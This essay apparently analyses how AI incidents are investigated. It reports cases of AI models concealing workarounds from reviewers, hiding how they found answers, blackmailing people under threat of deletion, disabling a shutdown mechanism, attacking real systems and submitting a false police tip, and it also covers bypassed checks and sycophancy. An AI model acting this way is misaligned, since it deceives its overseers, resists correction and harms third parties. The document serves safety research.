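Anthropic was concerned that training on this episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it internally represented doing so as morally wrong, and that the habit might spread. The concern rightly doesn't depend on any harm having occurred, but it is only warranted if the feature means what its label suggests. A feature that responds to confessions of guilt could also respond to milder text about falling short, such as an apology for not being able to do something as asked, which an agent without the right tool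 might well produce. Anthropic tested some related features by steering, but for this episode it reports only that the feature was active.

It is also doubtful that there was a restriction. Nobody had decided that the model should not delete files, and the task required it to. During the exercise, the missing tool could have meant either that deletion was prohibited or that someone had forgotten to provide the tool. If the same thing had happened on a customer's server and the emptied files had been the only copies of the invoices, the transcript and the activation would have been identical up to that point, but the label would look like proof that the model knew it was doing wrong. To find out whether the feature gives any warning, researchers could compare other runs with a missing tool where the model stopped and asked with those where it found a workaround.

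### What OpenAI's testers noticed

Remarks by people raise the same difficulty as internal features. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or excessively flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

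OpenAI published its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Before launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions and usage. OpenAI decided to launch on the strength of these results, despite the testers' vague unease.

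OpenAI later wrote that the testers had been "hinting at something important" and that launching had been the wrong call. Their complaints about tone are easy to read as warnings about flattery now that the flattery is known, but before the launch they would also have fitted a model that had become colder, wordier or too fond of jokes. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had made similar complaints about updates that turned out well. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if somebody found each of them slightly off, the complaint gave almost no information about whether this one had a serious problem.

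When testers say an update seems slightly off, the strength of that warning depends on how often they say the same about good updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers call 90% of the faulty ones slightly off. If they also say this about half of the good ones, an update they call slightly off has about a 17% chance of a serious fault. If they say it about only one good update in 20, the chance is 67%. A 17% chance might justify another day of testing, while a 67% chance would justify stopping the launch. OpenAI could check its own records to see which rate is closer to that of its testers.

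Some of the faults in the decision were visible before the launch, and an investigator can identify them without relying on the flattery that followed:

- The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its own published principles discouraged it, but none of its launch tests measured it. Good scores on the other tests therefore gave little reassurance about this risk.
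- The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company then relied on a test of whether users liked the result. People often like being agreed with. An update that had become too agreeable could be expected to pass this test about as easily as a good one, so passing it was weak evidence against sycophancy.
- OpenAI had experts try each model partly to catch problems that its automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. Overruling the experts because those evaluations and tests looked good defeats much of the purpose of asking them.

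It is less clear that the company could have known what the unease was about. The company also says that people had increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice over the previous year, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That may be true, but records of what staff knew about such use in early 2025 would be better evidence than the company's later account.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching the update. Users who tried it seemed to like it, nobody had named a specific problem, and the company could reverse the change in about a day. But an update that reaches hundreds of millions of people can do harm in a day, and asking the uneasy testers to spend longer with the model and describe what bothered them would have taken little time or effort. On the facts available then, the decision looks poor mainly because the measurements OpenAI trusted couldn't detect a risk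 it already knew about, and that would be just as true if the update had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgment, even when the measurements look good. Whether this is a good rule depends on how many sound updates it would delay, which the company doesn't estimate. The new tests for sycophancy are easier to defend, because they measure a risk that the company had recognised before it caused problems.

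### A false tip that did no harm

A risky action can look minor when its result is harmless, just as a weak warning sign looks strong after a bad result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers several kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. For example, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. One model submitted a sensitive form to a police department.

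Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms.

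The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records. Nobody had passed it to investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Bonifacic (2026) began *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* by expressing relief that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources.

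The tip was labeled spam only after the model had submitted it. Before that, the model had in its context an unsolved killing and a form that the police use to collect evidence, and it invented a witness. Those facts are enough to judge the action, and they would be the same if a detective had spent a week looking for the person in the tip. The harmless outcome also doesn't show that the risk was small. If one in 20 such tips reached a detective, the other 19 would still end as this one did.

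Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it considers the behaviour much less severe than the four earlier cybersecurity incidents. That ranking could be justified without considering impact, because breaking into someone else's system is arguably worse than filling in a form. But a reader can't easily tell how much the mild results influenced it. One check would be to ask whether the company would have ranked the false tip the same way if the police had questioned somebody because of it.

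Although the case caused no harm, Anthropic published the details and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That compares well with the participants in the hospital experiment by Lea and colleagues, who thought it less important to investigate incidents that had done little damage. But severity influenced the order of the search. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company looked first for incidents as serious as the earlier ones and then for milder cases. This is sensible when there are more transcripts than anyone can read, but it may be one reason why the police did not hear about the tip for more than eleven weeks.

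Now that the tip is public, the gap in the instructions looks obvious. Whoever wrote them had thought about purchases and accounts, and should probably have thought about forms too, since it was foreseeable in July that a model visiting random pages would find some forms that real people read. A false witness statement to the police was much harder to foresee, and the list of prohibitions surely has other gaps that no run has exposed yet. An invented form entry would not have been much of a warning either, because a model making up example tasks can be expected to make up names and messages too. Rijo notes that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs with such behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether the false tip was a rare event or the one invented message among many that happened to reach the police.

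## What happens when the obvious internal cause is tested?

When early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took unsafe or rule-breaking actions, features representing such actions were often active, which made them look like the cause. But when Anthropic's researchers strongly amplified features of this kind, the model often stopped misbehaving. The directions that made destructive actions more common included one for feeling peaceful. Someone who had only read the activations would have had little reason to expect either result.

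### Steering the destructive actions

Anthropic reran real transcripts from just before a destructive action, meaning one that was hard to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised or had ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's work and changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Starting so late makes failures common enough to measure, but it also keeps everything before that point the same. The experiment can therefore help explain why the model took the last step, but not how it reached that point.

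The researchers tested three kinds of direction: sparse autoencoder features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. They built the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling a given emotion, and the persona vectors by prompting models to act with different personalities. They chose candidates that seemed likely to matter, judging by what each appeared to represent.

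Unexpectedly, adding directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding directions for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, or for personas such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", made them rarer. The model was also less likely to write out its reasoning before acting under the positive emotions, and more likely to do so under the other directions. Anthropic had generally found that such deliberation made destructive actions less likely.

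Anthropic suspects a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood. A negative emotion would then lead the model to stop, think and notice the risks. This is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result. If frustration had made the model more destructive, someone could have explained that just as easily by saying that frustrated people lash out. The explanation can be tested, though Anthropic doesn't report doing so. If "peaceful" works by making the model deliberate less, most of its effect should disappear when the model has to write the same amount of reasoning in every run.

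The researchers also examined unsteered runs, comparing the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and negative emotions and careful personas were less active. The same directions therefore differed in the expected way without steering, which steering experiments alone can't show.

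However, the model stopped to think in all of the control runs, so the difference may reflect acting versus thinking as much as destructive versus safe actions. A third group of runs, in which the model did something harmless without stopping to think, would help distinguish these explanations. If "peaceful" were just as active before harmless actions, it would be a sign that the model was about to act, but a poor warning of damage.

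### Two ways to stop the same search

In one of the transcripts, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it didn't have the credentials to sign it. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer in increasingly intrusive ways for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested one of the most intrusive steps. An investigator looking for a cause would probably suspect this feature first.

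Anthropic steered the feature in both directions, and the model searched for the credentials less often in both cases. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model didn't consider looking for them and continued the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model often called the task unsafe and declined to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, but at higher strengths the model refused instead. An investigator who tried only one strength could therefore conclude that such a feature causes misbehaviour, prevents it or has no effect.

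Anthropic's explanation is that these features both represent the risky action and carry a negative judgment of it. A small increase would prompt the model to consider the action and make it more likely, while a large one would strengthen the disapproval until the model refuses. As support, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top.

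The similarity is small. The cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and each of the top three emotions' directions is 0.13, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would nearly always have a cosine closer to 0, so the overlap is probably real. But less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017) lies along any one of these emotions. Researchers could test the dual-role account more directly by removing the part of the feature that overlaps with the negative emotions and steering with what is left. If the account is right, strengthening the remainder should produce fewer refusals and more searching.

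The strengths are also hard to relate to the incident, because Anthropic states them as a fraction of the average size of the model's activations. A reader can't tell how they compare with the level the feature reached while the model was searching. Che and Li's warning about unnaturally strong steering applies here. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a suitable check, steering by the amount the activations change between two matched prompts. Weakening has a similar problem, because subtracting a direction at every token can push the activations below zero, where autoencoder features don't usually go.

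### Awareness and cause

The credential search gives some support both to the claim that the model represented the action as unsafe and to the separate claim that this representation caused the action. The feature was active, so the model in some sense represented the risk. Weakening the feature made the search rarer, so the feature probably contributed something. But any plan to look for hidden credentials has to represent such a search somehow, so the feature could contribute to the search without explaining why the model carried it out.

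Anthropic speculates that the model went ahead despite its apparent awareness because its drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. The company points to other active features, including ones for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding something valuable. For this transcript, it reports steering only the "unsafe and risky code" feature, so this explanation is still a hypothesis based on the features' labels. If it is correct, weakening the persistence features should make the search rarer even if the risk feature stays equally active.

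In a later system card, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This also doesn't establish why the model takes them, though readers could easily take it as an explanation. If awareness mostly restrains such actions, as the dual-role account suggests, an investigator who removed it to make the model safer might make the model less safe.

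The researchers ran these experiments on earlier versions of Mythos Preview, in which destructive actions were more of a problem, and Anthropic warns that the final version may behave differently. The effect of steering individual features also often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. A feature that encouraged an action in one version might therefore do something else in the next, so an investigator should test the exact version that failed.

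Anthropic struggled to trace the changes in behaviour during post-training to particular internal representations. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour worked better, and found examples that had rewarded something very similar. The researchers concluded that specific training data may explain at least some of these actions better than any general internal mechanism. An investigator who started with a feature called "recklessness" might never have searched the training data.

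### Reading a cover-up from activations

Anthropic's accounts of two apparent cover-ups rely much more on reading activations. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, and set up the workaround to erase itself afterwards. In the second, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without mentioning what had happened.

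The evidence for the various claims about these episodes is uneven:

| Claim | What the model wrote or did | What its activations added |
|---|---|---|
| It knew the workaround was improper | It used the word "sneaky" | Features for backdoors and malware |
| It erased the workaround to avoid detection | It left a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean | Features for concealment and manipulation, and a verbalizer's phrase, "cleanup to avoid detection" |
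| It found the answer by accident | It was debugging an unrelated problem | No concerning features during the search |
| It hid how it got the answer | It widened its margin of error and reasoned that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Features for avoiding suspicion |
| It regarded its own excuse as somewhat dishonest | It reasoned that its actions had been unintentional | Features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" |

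The model's own reasoning describes how to avoid looking suspicious, which is enough to support the claim that it hid how it got the answer, even without the activations. The claim that its excuse was dishonest rests only on the activations. A feature for rationalisation might respond to anything that reads like an excuse, including a true one, and Anthropic thought the original search was a genuine accident.

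The claim about erasing the workaround is the hardest to settle. Anthropic accepts that the comment gives a technically plausible reason for the erasure, and relies on the activations to conclude that the model was covering its tracks. The company doesn't report steering in either episode, but researchers could easily test the model's reason by changing the environment. They could tell the model that a separate log records every change, so that erasing the workaround would hide nothing. If the model still erased it, tidiness would become a more likely explanation. They could also remove the need for clean file comparisons. If the model then still erased the workaround, but only when that would hide something, the case for concealment would be much stronger.

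In the second episode, the features for cheating showed little activity during the search and became active once the answer appeared. This comparison within the run is better evidence than a single reading. But these are only two transcripts, both from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

A third transcript shows how much depends on interpretation. A safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, much as they were in the cover-ups. But the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting around a check and did not show that it thought this was wrong. The features in the cover-up cases should be interpreted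 just as carefully. After a second block, the model gave up and wrote a clean script. Knowing this may have made the charitable interpretation easier to accept, although there is no evidence that it did.

### Testing a motive by changing the situation

People seem to reason differently when they can run a test. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight practitioners first examined a model using attribution alone, and all reasoned from correlations. One said it was possible to guess that the model had probably recognised some text. When they could also steer the model, all eight tested at least one causal hypothesis, and six stated theirs beforehand. Five volunteered limits to what they had shown, although one of them also called a successful fix "a proof for the hypothesis". The study was small, and because all the participants used the tools in the same order, it can't rule out that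 they would have become more careful with practice anyway.

Investigators can also test explanations without touching the model's internals. *Model Incrimination* (2026), by Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, starts from the premise that bad behaviour doesn't establish a bad motive. The researchers read a model's written reasoning for ideas about why it acted, then check those ideas mainly by changing the prompt or the environment. Nobody can look up the true motive, so they rely on agreement between independent experiments. They practised on six environments in which models do something worrying.

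*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by the same team, calls this work model forensics. It counts an action as misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was doing harm. The model's awareness therefore helps distinguish the two, even when it didn't cause the action. The distinction also affects the remedy. If a confused model deletes a monitoring program, requiring it to ask a human before any deletion may be enough, but a model that meant to disable the monitoring would look for a way around that rule.

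The post reviews ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was going to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were treating the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown instruction came first, the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence against the obvious explanation, self-preservation, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have kept resisting.

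The blackmail case is less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test scenario where it faced deletion. Its prompt told it to analyse its situation and what that meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction doesn't explain the remaining 18%, and it may have raised the rate by prompting the model to think about its own survival, in which case self-preservation would still be part of the explanation. However, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which is evidence against that possibility.

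Removing one thing at a time can also miss causes. In earlier case studies by Singh and Kroiz, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's fundraising email and discovered that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several possible motives together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect while stronger motives remained but noticeably lowered the rate once they were gone, so an investigator who tested the country only on its own would have wrongly dismissed it as a cause.

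The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to the size of these effects. Ethical content mattered most, but the model gave another reason more often. The disclosure rate also depended on who would receive the email, from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. Regulators and reporters could have acted on the ethical problem, but they received the disclosure in only 23% and 29% of runs, so concern for people with money at stake seems to have played a part too.

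### A lazy model that may not have been hiding anything

Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to some software and save its work. The software already contained many errors, and the check would block saving until the model fixed them all. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

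The obvious explanation is laziness, and the researchers tested it. If the model took the shortcut because of the amount of work, it should do so less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood and thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, its answers should sometimes show this when it is asked about the same situation in the third person, but they never did. Either result could have come out the other way, so together they support laziness much more strongly than the remarks in the model's reasoning could alone.

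The researchers next tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide its shortcut, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong. The model might have noticed that it was in a test, misunderstood the choice, or known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover it up.

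Some invented numbers show how much a weak test limits the conclusion. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that the model knowingly went against the user, which is odds of one to four. A working test would always expose this, but there is a 40% chance that the test doesn't work. A clean result is then 40% as likely from a guilty model as from an innocent one:

¼ × 0.4 = 1/10

The suspicion falls to about 9%. Repeating the test a thousand times won't lower it further, because a broken test comes out clean every time. Evidence that the test probably works would lower it much more. If the chance of a broken test were only 5%, the same clean result would reduce the suspicion to about 1%. The researchers could check the test by instructing a model to hide its shortcuts and seeing whether it picks the narrow review.

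The post recommends such positive controls, but it also advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have worked. This advice is understandable because badly designed experiments are common. It is also risky, because an investigator who counts successful predictions in favour of an explanation and blames the experiment for failed ones can defend almost any explanation. It is safer to show that the test can detect the behaviour before running it on the model under suspicion.

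### When the innocent explanation comes from hindsight

The ten cases with innocent explanations aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often worrying behaviour turns out to be harmless. An investigator who reads them may still start to expect an innocent explanation. The tests also vary in how well they distinguish guilt from innocence. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's general ability at maths, and often copied answers from the practice questions into that model's instructions. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgment. But a person who was knowingly cheating might also stop if they had to sign a statement after every step, so the result fits either explanation.

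In July 2026, Anthropic first reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

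By then its researchers had tested the explanation on Mythos 5, which had published a harmful software package on a public website. They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

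The July explanation was partly right. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's beliefs about what was real therefore affected its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that the model tended to continue what it had already been doing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it immediately in 90% of runs if it came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

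The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar pattern after Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during one of the institute's tests. The model had called this person a "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model was working from, all suggesting or stating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

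Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model as engaging in motivated reasoning, based partly on a list of 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the person was simulated. The researchers already knew that the person was real when they compiled the list, and every argument on it supports the wrong conclusion. Some would be invalid whatever the truth, such as the circular argument that the test must be solvable, so the person must be part of it. Others depend on how much to infer from a piece of evidence, such as a project having few downloads, and people who know that a conclusion is false may judge the arguments for it more harshly. This is less of a problem for the finding that Mythos 5 used these arguments more than other models, because the researchers applied the same list to all of them. To check the rest of this evidence, they could ask judges who don't know whether the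 person is real to rate the arguments.

A good outcome can also mislead investigators. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped attacking it. Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model recognised the name, allowing up to ten further actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript could wrongly conclude that the model stops once it realises its target is real.

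## Does explaining a failure afterwards mean it could have been predicted?

A convincing explanation of a failure is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. In one 2026 experiment, tools that read a model's activations did not help reviewers predict what would change its behaviour. In another, a model that was good at repairing failed runs afterwards did clearly worse when it had to step in during the same runs, although three other models showed no significant gap. More encouragingly, an internal feature rose in models trained on too little bad data to affect their scores on a standard test.

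Explaining, predicting and recognising a failure are separate tasks. In the invented case of the deleted invoices, an investigator might explain that the agent mistook "archive_old" for leftovers because of its name. To make a prediction from that explanation, the investigator would have to say, before anyone reran the agent, whether it would still delete the folder if it were named "invoices". The investigator could get this wrong even if the explanation was persuasive. Recognising the failure as it unfolded would have meant stopping the agent just before the delete command, without knowing whether this was one of the many clean-up jobs that end well.

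### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction with an automated system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For the test described here, it runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments on each behaviour. A smaller version, which produces training data, runs five to eight experiments with 10 responses each.

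In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

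Other predictions would have been just as reasonable beforehand, even though the misleading names now look like the obvious cause. Someone might have blamed the surrounding code, or expected a comment explaining what the parameters really did to prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when given the function alone, and still made it 73% of the time with such a comment.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the investigating model's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each question in their test gives a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss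 because the investigating model chose each one for testing.

A predictor, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools: an activation oracle, an activation verbalizer or a sparse autoencoder. It could read Gemma's activations but not change them, because steering the model would have come close to running the experiment.

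The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
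| Transcript and activation verbalizer | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also varied how many queries Opus could make and how many tokens it could inspect. Across these settings, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The researchers also found no improvement with a second target model, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

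The selected claims each had a concrete cause and a reproducible effect, which might be expected to favour the tools. The result was the same on all 4,433 claims without this selection.

### Why the activation tools didn't help

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. It needed the connection between them, which the verbalizer's descriptions stated explicitly for only three (0.6%) of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

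Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its score by 0.001, so they added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the transcript alone.

The tools also made the predictor more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. With the verbalizer, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These changes roughly cancelled out in the overall score. But the drop matters more to an investigator looking for the cause of one failure, because missing a real cause is the more serious mistake.

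In one of the misleading cases, an activation reading supported a coherent but wrong explanation. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". xQc is a famous streamer, and the verbalizer's descriptions at that name were about generating examples of famous streamers. The predictor that saw these descriptions concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using the name when the investigating model changed that default. The predictor that saw only the transcript noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

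The verbalizer did help in other cases. In one, Gemma wrongly described a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it, and the predictor at first attributed the error to the surrounding code. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation at every token but never mentioned the surrounding code. This correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised an association with the fragment itself.

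These results contrast with earlier successes in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden habit into a model and test whether a tool helps others find it. The trained habit often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the causes were usually ordinary parts of the prompt. An AI incident could be of either kind, and a tool that found a planted habit may not help an investigator find the reason for an untrained one.

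Some researchers value these tools for suggesting explanations, which they then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are needed even for this. In retrospect, they found none of the causes the verbalizer had suggested in four published cases very surprising. That could easily be hindsight bias, because they already knew the answers. They therefore described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the cases appeared, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

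Having models guess the cause from written descriptions is a good way to check whether it was guessable, because the models didn't know the answer. However, the people who wrote the descriptions did know it, and may have included details that pointed to it. The test would be more convincing if the descriptions had been written before anyone found the cause.

Written explanations can also fail as predictions. In a version of the experiment with visible reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigating model moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 responses, although the show's popularity hadn't changed.

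Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour in the style of CHIVE's reports. When they gave these explanations to other models, the weaker ones got better at predicting the effects of edits and the stronger ones got worse. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently but were often wrong. A confident, detailed account of a failure may therefore leave a capable reader worse informed than the transcript alone would.

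### How far the result applies to system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, but those investigations may not be equally uninformative. A blog post by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), gives several reasons. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average one.

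System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, whereas CHIVE tests what would have changed its behaviour. A reading that detects a suspicion or a belief can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the cause of an action. But investigators often take such readings after the model has acted, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. This is a serious problem when reconstructing a failure, because if the concealment feature becomes active only after the agent has deleted the evidence, it could reflect the agent processing its own transcript.

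Many claims about what a model believed imply a prediction. For example, the claim that a model regarded a workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have used the workaround had it believed otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence". They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

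These are fair reasons for caution, but none is evidence that the tools work better on harder cases. CHIVE uses simple behaviours because researchers can check the answers. An investigator who can test a cause by editing the prompt should do so. Such testing cost Karvonen and colleagues about $2 per behaviour in fees for the investigating model. The tools matter most when no such test is possible, which is also when a wrong reading is hardest to catch.

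### Repairing a failure afterwards and preventing it live

CHIVE's predictors knew what the model had done and had to predict what would change it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared diagnosing a failed run with intervening during the run. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Their tasks contained traps such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. An automatic check, rather than a human judge, compared the final records with the correct result.

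The researchers collected 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. For each run, another model chose one step and one action to replace it. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone. They did this five times.

An agent may succeed on a second try by luck, so the researchers also ran a placebo, in which they replayed the agent's own action at the same step and let it continue five times. They call the difference causal repair:

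causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In one run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations. In the placebo continuations, which kept the agent's original action, it succeeded in one of five, so these repairs scored 100% − 20%, or 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, but it succeeded three times out of five with its original refund, so the change scored −60. Without the placebo, the change would have scored zero and looked useless rather than harmful.

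The placebo also gives investigators a rough check on the feeling that a failure had to happen. In this run, the agent avoided the failure in three of five continuations from step 42, just before it had originally failed. Five is a small sample, but a reader of the original log would have had no reason to suspect that the outcome was still so uncertain.

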